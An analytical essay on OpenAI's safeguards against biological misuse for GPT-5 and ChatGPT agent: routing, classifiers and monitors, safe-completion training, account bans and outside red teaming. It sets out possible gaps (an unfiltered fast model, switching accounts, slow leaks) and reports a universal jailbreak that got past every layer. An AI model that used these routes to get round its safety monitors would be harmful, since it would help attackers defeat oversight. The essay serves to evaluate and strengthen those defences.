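OpenAI almost certainly treated only gpt-5-thinking as High, not every GPT-5 model. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation concerned gpt-5-thinking, and in May 2026 OpenAI described a later fast model as the first of its kind to be treated as High. OpenAI's wording is not quite consistent, because in one place it wrote that it was treating "this launch" as High, which could mean every GPT-5 model.

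### The pro setting and the mini model

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High "regardless of whether it is run inside or outside" the pro setting, which adds parallel computation.

Extra computation can matter a good deal. If a model finds the fault in a failed experiment 40% of the time, four independent attempts would include at least one right answer about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), though the model would still have to select the right one.

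OpenAI ran its biology tests on the pro setting but did not repeat its ordinary safety tests there, such as those for hate speech, because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong proxy. The difference makes sense because whether a model refuses a request depends mostly on its training, which is the same in both settings.

OpenAI gave no reason for covering gpt-5-thinking-mini. One good reason is that ChatGPT switches users to the mini versions when they reach a usage limit, so without coverage a user could have avoided the filters just by reaching that limit. Smaller models also aren't always weaker. In OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it was the first model to solve one of the scenarios.

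The mini model's biology training was also slightly more effective. The model gave unsafe answers to about 6% of the red teamers' difficult prompts, compared with 8% for gpt-5-thinking.

### No stated reason for leaving out the fast models

OpenAI did not explain why it left gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano out of the High biological designation. It wrote that the whole GPT-5 series falls short of High in cybersecurity, but did not say the same about the fast models in biology. An appendix gives standard safety results for gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano on disallowed content, jailbreaks and images, but no results on their biological capabilities.

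The most likely explanation is that OpenAI thought these models were clearly below the threshold. It described only gpt-5-thinking as close to High. Speed and cost may also have been factors. The second biology filter is a reasoning model, and waiting for its output would slow down a model that people use because it is fast.

### One biology question in ChatGPT

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT why a routine cell culture keeps dying.

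1. The router picks a model. Danger is not among the criteria that OpenAI lists for it. A one-line question probably goes to gpt-5-main. If the student pastes in two pages of notes and asks ChatGPT to think hard, the question probably goes to gpt-5-thinking.
2. If gpt-5-thinking answers, one filter recognises the topic as biology and another judges whether the answer is safe to show. Ordinary cell culture should pass. OpenAI also scans conversations with this model for signs that a user is trying to make a biological threat.
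3. If gpt-5-main answers, the student relies on that model's own training. OpenAI lists no biology filter at this point.
4. If the student has reached a usage limit, a mini version answers. The filters cover gpt-5-thinking-mini but, as far as OpenAI has said, not gpt-5-main-mini.

The student's next question may go to a different model. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the filters also check gpt-5-main's earlier answers once gpt-5-thinking takes over a conversation.

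### Does the router open a gap?

Which model answers makes very little difference to the student, but how much it matters for someone trying to make a weapon depends on how much gpt-5-main could add to what that person could already do. The evidence on this is indirect.

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, the fast model, scored 25.5% on a set of difficult medical conversations, against 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking. The two were much closer on short factual questions without web access, at 46% and 55%, so gpt-5-main lagged more on hard problems than on factual recall. Nano answered only 11% of the factual questions correctly, so it is unlikely to provide serious help.

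This is fairly reassuring. A novice whose experiment has failed needs a model that can work out why, and gpt-5-main was probably poor at that. It was better at recalling facts, but novices could already find many of those facts with a search engine in 2021, so recalling them would add little uplift. People had also been using its predecessor, GPT-4o, for more than a year, so if gpt-5-main was only slightly more capable in biology, leaving it out didn't create much new risk. But OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed 2021 baseline, so GPT-4o's availability doesn't justify leaving gpt-5-main out if either model gives real help.

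However, GPT-4o had beaten the average human score on the older, easier version of the virology test. Also, when OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. Those prompts weren't about biology, but the results suggest that gpt-5-main's training was a weaker barrier than gpt-5-thinking's, and training was the only barrier OpenAI listed for gpt-5-main.

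The router also splits one person's questions between models. OpenAI relies partly on spotting attackers who make repeated attempts, but the biology scanning it described covers gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, so it might miss the attempts that went to gpt-5-main.

The fast model's limits probably closed most of the gap. OpenAI could have made a much stronger case by discussing how gpt-5-main did on its five biology tests.

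According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. The Decoder did not report which models wrote the guides, so its article doesn't settle whether the gap in coverage was real. Guides from gpt-5-main would show that it was, while guides from gpt-5-thinking would mean the filters had let them through.

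OpenAI could also have used the router as a safeguard, by sending every biology question to a model with filters. It soon did something similar for another kind of risk. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that in September 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the system may switch to a reasoning model during a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics", deciding message by message. He did not mention biology.

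### Developers and their users in the API

In the API, developers send requests to OpenAI and pass the answers on to their customers. OpenAI acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether the developer or a customer is behind a dangerous request.

To help tell end users apart, OpenAI added a field called safety_identifier, in which the developer puts a code for each one. OpenAI recommends hashing the person's username or email address, which produces a string that is the same every time but doesn't directly reveal who the person is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID. OpenAI notes that an older field named "user" had served the same purpose.

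The field is optional, but if OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it will recommend that the developer use the field and may revoke access if the developer declines.

OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, it gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5.

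OpenAI can act against a single end user instead, if the developer has supplied identifiers:

- **Where it suspects a violation,** it can hold back the answer while it runs extra checks. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it.
- **Where it is highly confident,** it blocks the identifier from its models. OpenAI says that it currently has no way to unblock one.

Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students, and one of them keeps asking for help with a weapon. If the company sends OpenAI an identifier for each student, OpenAI can block only that student. Otherwise, OpenAI sees a single suspicious organisation, and all 50,000 students could lose the service after about a week. The company therefore has a strong reason to send identifiers, whatever it thinks about biological risk. But a student whom OpenAI blocks by mistake has no obvious way to regain access.

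The system depends heavily on the developer. A blocked student can get a new identifier by opening another account with the tutoring company, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. Because each company creates its own identifiers, someone blocked in one product could often start again in another.

OpenAI looks for signs that a developer is trying to bypass the biological safeguards, and can then withhold each answer until monitoring has finished, suspend the account or have staff review it. It may also require payment or identity details before allowing full use of gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

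OpenAI has agreements with some business customers not to retain the text its models generate for them. It still screens that text for biological and chemical harm and can act on what it finds, though its staff presumably have less evidence if they later check whether a flag was right.

It is also unclear whether the checks covered nano. OpenAI listed it as one of three GPT-5 models for the API but named only gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini in its biological rules. The developer guide refers only to "GPT-5", so OpenAI may have applied the checks to nano in practice.

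OpenAI later extended the approach to cybersecurity. If suspicious cyber activity passes a set level, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the end user responsible, or the entire organisation if it hasn't supplied identifiers.

### The split in later releases

After GPT-5, OpenAI kept separate fast and thinking models and renamed the fast ones "Instant". It did not treat an Instant model as High until May 2026, but its wording before then was easy to misread as covering Instant models. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology, without distinguishing Instant from Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has a similar phrase about "other recent models".

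The addendum also seems to conflict with Wall Street Journal reporting, summarized by The Decoder, that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. Both could be true if the newspaper meant an internal rating separate from the public label, but The Decoder's short summary doesn't make this clear.

The technical reason for the split was also weakening. GPT-5.1 Instant could decide to think before answering, so a "fast" model could now reason. OpenAI still made few changes to its safeguards for these models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the approach as largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant.

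On 5 May 2026, almost nine months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI extended the High label to an Instant model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The company treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and gave it automated monitors and account enforcement. The model scored below the 36.4% expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, and below the models OpenAI compared it with. It beat the median expert on the virology questions, as did every model in that comparison.

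OpenAI gave no separate argument for the biological label. For cybersecurity, it said it had tested the model at a much higher reasoning effort than customers would get, to find its maximum ability. If OpenAI had judged gpt-5-main by how capable it could be made, rather than by how it ran in ChatGPT, it might have applied the label differently in 2025. But gpt-5-main was not among the models that OpenAI described as trained to reason, so it may have had less untapped ability.

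According to the same card, GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, did worse than earlier models on some synthetic tests of its biological safety training. OpenAI then tested the model together with its automated monitors, and the combination did significantly better than the model alone.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High label to all three models in the new family, including Luna, the fastest. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, so models with the same label could have different checks. Around that release, OpenAI told users whose requests needed extra safety checks that they could retry "with a faster model", which might be less capable. That advice makes sense only if OpenAI relied on the faster model's limits to make up for lighter checks. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity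 requests*, drops the suggestion and advises users to narrow the request.

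## The safeguards that were switched on

OpenAI protected the models it treated as High by training them not to give dangerous help in biology, running automated filters on their conversations, reviewing and banning accounts, and guarding the models' weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. The filters and account checks work only when people use a model through OpenAI, so a stolen copy would have neither.

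### The attack OpenAI planned for

OpenAI designed these layers around a threat model, a detailed account of how someone might use its models to cause severe harm. It wrote the threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, some of them from SecureBio. They started with the kinds of harm a High model might lead to, then identified the steps an attacker would have to complete, the help AI could give at each step, and the weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the attacker might exploit. For example, an attacker might use jailbreaks, gaps in policy or stolen accounts, spread questions over several accounts, or come back after a ban.

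The threat model covers help for novices and help for experts, in both cases with known threats. OpenAI worked through one case in detail, a sequence of steps by which attackers might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and catalogued dozens of tactics along the way. It counts a step as critical if it meets three conditions:

- An attacker who fails at the step will be slowed down a great deal or give up.
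- Different kinds of attacker, such as states, terrorist groups and people acting alone, commonly have to take it.
- AI would play a central part in completing it.

Renting a workspace might meet the first two conditions but not the third. Working out why a delicate laboratory procedure keeps failing could well meet all three. OpenAI calls a step semi-critical if attackers commonly take it and AI would help, but some could complete it without AI.

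OpenAI concluded from this sequence that an attacker would have to "persistently probe the model" over weeks or months. Much of the defence depends on this premise, because repeated requests give OpenAI many chances to notice the attacker. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary on the launch, also concludes that the long timescale makes detection and intervention feasible.

The premise comes from a simulated sequence, not from observed attacks. It seems to fit novices better than experts. A novice needs help at almost every stage, while a trained virologist might need it only at the two or three points where they are stuck, and could finish before anyone reviewed the account. More capable models also weaken the premise. ChatGPT agent, for example, could combine several kinds of help in one answer, so an attacker would need fewer requests.

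OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. It says it will revisit those assumptions if relations between states become more hostile, if unexpectedly capable models become public, or if the number or regulation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, changes.

### Three classes of biological content

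OpenAI sorts biological content into classes and uses them to train the models, build the filters and pick out accounts for review. It published the three most important:

| Class | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that OpenAI links to real weapons work and that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders | Refuse |
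| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | Stay general and give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly equip someone to run experiments or obtain materials | Answer |

The high-risk class causes most of the difficulty because it includes a lot of ordinary science. OpenAI says it covers work on vaccines and therapies. A researcher whose vaccine strain grows poorly may need the same advice as an attacker with that problem. In June, OpenAI said the default for the general public would "err on the side of caution". The models would give high-level insights that an expert could use, but leave out enough detail to stop a novice from misusing them.

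This approach relies on experts being able to fill in the missing steps. It protects less well against malicious experts, who can fill them in too, although a general answer also adds less to what they already know.

The published definitions leave some gaps. Routine practical advice, such as how to rescue a dying cell culture, is too practical for the low-risk class but doesn't obviously involve a biological agent. Abrin, one of the two subjects of OpenAI's novice quizzes, is a toxin and does not replicate, so help producing it falls outside the high-risk class as worded. OpenAI may cover both cases in the unpublished parts of the taxonomy.

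Chemistry is a larger omission. The High label covers it too, but all three published classes concern biology, and the first filter detects only biological content. OpenAI's general safety training covers requests for help with any kind of weapon, and the company screens some API traffic for chemical harm, but it has not described a chemical counterpart to the filters in ChatGPT.

### From refusals to safe completions

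OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. For GPT-5, it added a training method called safe completions, which changes what the training rewards.

Older models learned to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on whether they judged it acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, o3 received two requests for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, one that sounded like an engineering exercise and one that sounded more suspicious. It answered the first in full and refused the second. When GPT-5 received the engineering version, it declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and offered a calculation template without numbers.

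Biology has the same problem on a larger scale, because a would-be attacker can easily phrase a request as a student or a vaccine researcher would. This disguise matters less if training focuses on what the answer contains.

The method has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the written safety policy and has it produce example answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on those examples without showing it the policy. Each example follows one of three patterns: a direct answer to a harmless question, a general answer to a restricted one, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives.

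The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. The score is r = h × s, where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives when that isn't allowed. With invented scores, four possible replies to a request for help with growing a dangerous virus might compare like this:

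| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete laboratory instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with a few practical details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The formula strongly discourages complete instructions and also discourages unhelpful refusals. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that multiplying the two scores lets a large enough gain in helpfulness outweigh a small breach of the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but the formula achieves that only if the grader marks small breaches harshly.

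OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. To isolate its effect, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer than the other on dual-use prompts and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking gave a similar pattern, though those models differ in many other ways. The remaining failures were also less severe across the experiments, which matters in biology because the danger of an answer depends on how detailed and actionable it is.

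These prompts came mostly from ordinary users, so they are better evidence about ambiguous requests than about determined attacks. OpenAI had a separate test for attacks.

### How often training alone was enough

OpenAI tested the models' biology training, with the filters off, on two sets of prompts. One came from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety who were trying to extract forbidden help. The other resembled real traffic, filtered to contain mainly weaponization and dual-use requests. The table gives the share of safe answers from OpenAI's July and August cards.

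| Model | Red teamers' prompts | Prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 93.6% | 96.8% |

In July OpenAI compared the agent only with o4-mini, over which it gained ten percentage points on the red teamers' prompts. Its gain over o3, the more natural comparison, was five points. Even so, the agent's training cut unsafe answers by more than a quarter on the harder set and by about two-thirds on the other.

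gpt-5-thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT agent to the red teamers' prompts (7.9% against 12.1%), but slightly more to the prompts resembling traffic (4.3% against 3.1%). OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or confidence intervals, so the smaller difference may be noise.

OpenAI also took the red teamers' prompts from a campaign against ChatGPT agent. Nobody had adapted them to gpt-5-thinking, as a real attacker would, which may explain some of its lead on that set.

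### The two filters

OpenAI screens content with two automated filters. The topical classifier, a fast model, checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the reasoning monitor, a slower model, determines which class of the taxonomy it belongs to and therefore whether the user may see it. Using two filters presumably saves time and money, since most conversations aren't about biology and never need the slower model.

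In each turn of a conversation, the filters check the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool calls is especially useful for ChatGPT agent, which could otherwise take a harmful action online before writing any answer.

OpenAI reports each filter's recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, the topical classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. OpenAI had set the classifier's cut-off to catch at least 95% of biology content. It could tolerate false alarms because they only make the reasoning monitor check conversations unnecessarily. A miss is more serious because the content never reaches the monitor.

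The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a test that OpenAI made deliberately hard. The test included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor would probably do better on typical content.

A precision of 64.7% means that about one in three of the examples the monitor flagged was acceptable. Precision on real traffic could be far lower, because dangerous content is rare. Suppose that one biology answer in 1,000 is dangerous and that the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would block about ten safe ones and, on average, 0.84 dangerous ones, so more than nine in ten blocked answers would be harmless. OpenAI accepts such errors, writing that its filters "will sometimes accidentally prevent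 safe uses of the product".

For GPT-5, OpenAI used the same filter models and republished the July figures without testing the filters again. Its framework allows it to reuse safeguards, and its red teamers did test gpt-5-thinking with a prototype of the monitoring switched on. But the monitor's accuracy depends partly on the answers it classifies. Safe-completion training encourages general answers instead of full explanations, and some of these will fall close to the line between high-risk and low-risk content, where the monitor is least reliable.

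OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke had said in June that even 99% would not be good enough, and none of the published results on hard cases is close to that. Dataconomy understood him to mean the testing of new models before release. According to Axios, he also said that human monitoring and enforcement had to catch harmful uses that the automated checks missed, quickly enough to "prevent the harm from materializing". He seems to have been describing the whole system, so it is important to know how well the layers work together.

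### What the layers might add up to

OpenAI has not published an overall figure for the system, but its July results allow a rough calculation for ChatGPT agent. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning an answer that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

1. On the red teamers' prompts, the model's training fails 12.1% of the time (1 − 0.879).
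2. The filters block an unsafe answer if the topical classifier recognises it as biology and the reasoning monitor then flags it. Both happen 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 80.4% of the time, so 19.6% of unsafe answers get through.
3. The share of attacks that get past everything is 0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 2.4%.

The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking, with an initial failure rate of 7.9%, gives about 1.5%.

If the failure rate is 2.4% and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.024)ⁿ, or about 91% for 100 attempts. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the filters caught nothing.

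| Attempts | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT agent, filters useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 21% | 14% | 72% |
| 50 | 70% | 54% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 91% | 79% | Over 99.9% |

On these numbers, a patient attacker will almost certainly get an unsafe answer, but one answer is far from enough to complete a weapon, and the failed attempts leave evidence. The filters block about four unsafe answers for every one that reaches the user. If OpenAI banned a user at the first blocked answer, the chance of collecting five unsafe answers before being banned would be 0.196⁵, or about 1 in 3,500. An attacker who opened a new account after each ban could still collect five after about 20 bans. Account enforcement therefore matters at least as much as the accuracy of either filter, and its value depends on how hard it is for banned users to return.

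The calculation is only an illustration, mainly because the layers probably don't fail independently. The model and the monitor are both language models, and OpenAI built both around the same taxonomy, so a request disguised well enough to get past one may also get past the other. If all of the model's unsafe answers also got past the filters, the pass rate would be 12.1%. A universal jailbreak would be worse, because later attempts would also succeed. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested the agent's safeguards, warned that they relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

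The 2.4% figure may also be too high. The filters check each turn at several points, so they have more than one chance to stop an attack, and an "unsafe" answer can be wrong or too vague to help anyone.

The figures also come from three different test sets. OpenAI tested the training on expert attacks, the topical classifier on ordinary traffic, and the reasoning monitor on hard cases, including some that the previous monitor got wrong. Multiplying the results therefore doesn't give a figure for any real group of users. The classifier might well miss more than 4% of biology content when someone is trying to hide the subject.

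### Account reviews and bans

Besides filtering answers, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems pick out suspicious accounts, and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, help decide which to ban. OpenAI says it has measures against people who return under other accounts, and that it may notify the police in extreme cases. People need to review the flags because a single flag may be weak evidence about the user. A biologist working on vaccines could trigger several in a day.

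OpenAI relies on enforcement in case the other layers fail. It claims that if a dangerous answer reaches an attacker, it can detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. That is plausible if an attack takes months, but much less so if an expert needs only a few answers.

OpenAI tested the process by sending two days of its red teamers' traffic through it. The process queued every red teamer active on those days for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches people who attack the system intensively, but a careful attacker would ask fewer questions and mix them with innocent ones. OpenAI didn't report how long the bans took or how many legitimate users the process flagged over the same period.

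OpenAI's framework also lists tests of whether red teamers can create a given number of accounts without detection and of how well human reviewers meet their response times. Both would have been useful here, but OpenAI published results for neither. AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would be effective because it expected banned users to use multiple accounts. OpenAI's measures against returning users are meant to prevent this, but without test results it is hard to judge how well they work.

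### Guarding the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without OpenAI's filters or account checks, and could probably train away its refusals. The helpful-only version would be an even better target. OpenAI bases its case for safety on the claims that users can't get dangerous help, that enforcement will catch those who do, and that the helpful-only version is protected from theft.

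The public evidence for this claim is one paragraph in each system card. OpenAI writes that it protects the weights through access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on data leaving its systems, and monitoring, and that it has internal teams for threat intelligence, insider risk, and detecting and responding to attacks. The paragraph is nearly the same in both cards, and most of it had already appeared in OpenAI's June post, before the company treated any model as High. Readers can't tell from it whether security changed when the High label took effect.

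OpenAI requires much more than this for High models in the framework:

| What the framework requires | What the system cards disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat models for security, reviewed regularly, with internal and external assessments | A threat intelligence team |
| Several layers of defence, including data-centre security, separated networks and encryption | "Defense in depth" and hardened infrastructure, without details |
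| Strictly limited access to models, with multi-factor authentication | Access control, without details |
| Secure software development and checks on suppliers | Nothing |
| Round-the-clock monitoring, prompt patching and simulated attacks | Monitoring and a response team, but no test results |
| Regular audits by third parties, with findings summarised publicly from time to time | Nothing |

OpenAI may have had the controls that are blank in the table. The framework asks for public summaries of audit findings only "periodically", so a system card can omit them without breaking the rule. But the omission leaves outsiders with no way to check compliance.

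AI Lab Watch called the July paragraph "vacuous" and found it unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its own High standard. OpenAI wrote that it had activated the safeguards "associated" with High capability. Its framework requires High security controls for such models, so the statement reads most naturally as a claim to meet the standard, but OpenAI never says so directly. AI Lab Watch also argued that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly prove such a claim false. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the standard as vague, describing it as mostly principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust" and "Principle of Least Privilege".

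The criticism is serious because AI Lab Watch considers theft of the weights a greater danger than misuse by ordinary customers. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the controls were in place during the development of either model, although the framework requires them at that stage.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered AI Lab Watch directly. Its general position is that the public cards summarise an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish how its networks are arranged, but a weaker one for not stating whether the controls meet the High standard or whether an outside auditor has checked them, since neither fact would help a thief much.

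### "Sufficiently minimized"

For both launches, the Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concedes that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It accepts this risk because it expects such jailbreaks to be hard to find, may ban people who seek dangerous content, and expects to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks through its bug bounty and repair programmes.

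That last reason doesn't cover someone who found a jailbreak and meant to build a weapon, since they would have no reason to publish it. OpenAI would have to catch that person through monitoring and account reviews. AI Lab Watch thought the weakest assumption in the case was that users wouldn't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. The calculation above supports this concern, since the layers look fairly strong against a few attempts but much weaker against someone with a reliable method.

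Elsewhere in the July card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that unknown jailbreaks may exist. Its evidence could support only the weaker claim that the remaining risk is small enough.

OpenAI also lists narrower weak points and explains why it accepts each:

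- **Disputed boundaries.** Experts don't always agree on which dual-use content is dangerous, so some high-risk content may get through. OpenAI says its policy errs on the side of caution and that blocking harmless questions is the likelier mistake.
- **Slow leaks.** A user might collect harmless-looking pieces over many sessions and combine them into something dangerous. OpenAI calls the risk low on the strength of its hour-long novice quizzes, which could hardly test for a leak that takes weeks. The filters may not help much either if each piece, taken alone, is low-risk.
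- **Brief glimpses.** Users of ChatGPT agent might see forbidden content for a moment in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even if OpenAI then blocks the final answer. OpenAI thinks such content is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. This item is missing from the GPT-5 card, without an explanation.
- **Vetted users.** Safety will also depend on the security of the scientists and institutions to which OpenAI plans to give a less restricted model. OpenAI considers the risk minimal because it vets them.
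- **Developers and their customers.** For GPT-5, OpenAI added the difficulty of telling the two apart in the API, and says that red teaming validated its measures for doing so.

In the framework, OpenAI commits to setting an efficacy threshold, or minimum score, for each safeguard. The only threshold it published for these launches is 95% recall for the topical classifier. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% may have met a target OpenAI had set in advance, or the Safety Advisory Group may have accepted it because it trusted the other layers to catch what the monitor missed.

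## Testing of the safeguards by outside experts and governments

OpenAI relied on outside testers to find out whether the whole system would hold against people determined to break it, because its scores for individual filters couldn't show this. The testers were biologists it recruited, specialist testing organisations, and the bodies that test AI models for the UK and US governments. Before each launch, some of them got past the safeguards. By August the British testers thought the safeguards were much stronger, according to OpenAI, but they had still found an attack that bypassed every layer protecting gpt-5-thinking.

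### Sixteen biologists and ChatGPT agent

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who test its models. Each had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biosafety tests of OpenAI's reasoning models. They used a pre-release version of the ordinary web product, with the model's safety training and early versions of the filters in place. Each person picked a rubric based on one of the weapons pathways in OpenAI's threat model and tried to get answers from the model that would score as high as possible on it.

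The biologists made 179 submissions. They considered 110 of them unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious about harmless biology. Only 16 of the 179 had rubric scores above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

At least 94 of the submissions that the biologists considered unsafe therefore fell below OpenAI's thresholds. The biologists may have flagged anything that looked worrying, while the thresholds required enough detail to help someone build a weapon, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

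It is also unclear how many of the 16 were real failures. OpenAI dealt with each before launch, either by changing its filters or the product or by deciding after manual review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many it handled each way. It also did not say how many hours the biologists spent or how many of their attempts failed, so the campaign shows that OpenAI found and handled some weaknesses, but not how hard they were to find.

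FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all of the safeguard layers. It warned about a single point of failure in the monitoring of the agent while it reasons and uses tools, because the other defences relied heavily on that monitoring. FAR.AI still thought this approach better than checking only the final answer, because the monitor can take account of the model's intent while the model works on a request. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

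OpenAI ran a small test of its account bans, in which staff banned everyone who had been red teaming over two days. This test matters a lot because the company later played down two attacks on gpt-5-thinking by saying that the attackers would have triggered enforcement. But OpenAI reported no test in which people tried to break the safeguards without being banned.

### UK AISI's rounds of attack and repair

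The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more inside knowledge than any other tester whose work OpenAI has described. It began attacking the biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the agent's launch, and continued through the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post from September, lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
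- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the chains of thought of its monitors
- test set-ups with some safeguards, and the banning of accounts, switched off

UK AISI could read the monitor's reasons and look for flaws in them, while an ordinary attacker learns little about why a request failed. Switching off one layer also let the institute test the others, since a strong first layer can hide a weak second one. It could therefore find faults much faster than an outsider, and some of its attacks would have been very hard for an outsider to develop.

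UK AISI attacked a prototype over four rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. Early testing used o3 and an older set of safeguards. UK AISI found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and wrote in the July card that it would share the updated system for further testing, but it gave no result for that system.

The total of seven attacks is hard to interpret without knowing when UK AISI found each one. If the four rounds had produced four, two, one and no attacks, that would suggest the testers were running out of attacks to find. If the rounds had produced one, two, two and two, a fifth would probably have produced more. AI Lab Watch made a similar objection in July, saying that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities red teamers found but that it was unclear how hard it had become to find others.

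By September, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. As part of this work, it used a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against the monitors both to improve the monitors and to measure them. Good performance on that set is therefore weak evidence that the monitors would stop new jailbreaks.

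Other reports described faults in the product's configuration that could let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI's published recall figures could not have revealed such faults, because a filter that catches 96% of biology content in a test still misses anything that never reaches it. This is a strong argument for testing the finished product as well as its parts, and OpenAI said that this end-to-end testing had been especially useful.

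### A way past every layer of gpt-5-thinking

UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's trained refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content, but one of the jailbreaks evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its launch-day system card that this attack "is being patched", which suggests the fix was unfinished when GPT-5 was released.

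The tests of gpt-5-thinking are the closest thing to a published retest of OpenAI's July repairs to ChatGPT agent's safeguards, because the two systems used the same filter models. After OpenAI had patched seven universal attacks, testers with the same kind of inside access as the earlier testers found at least one more.

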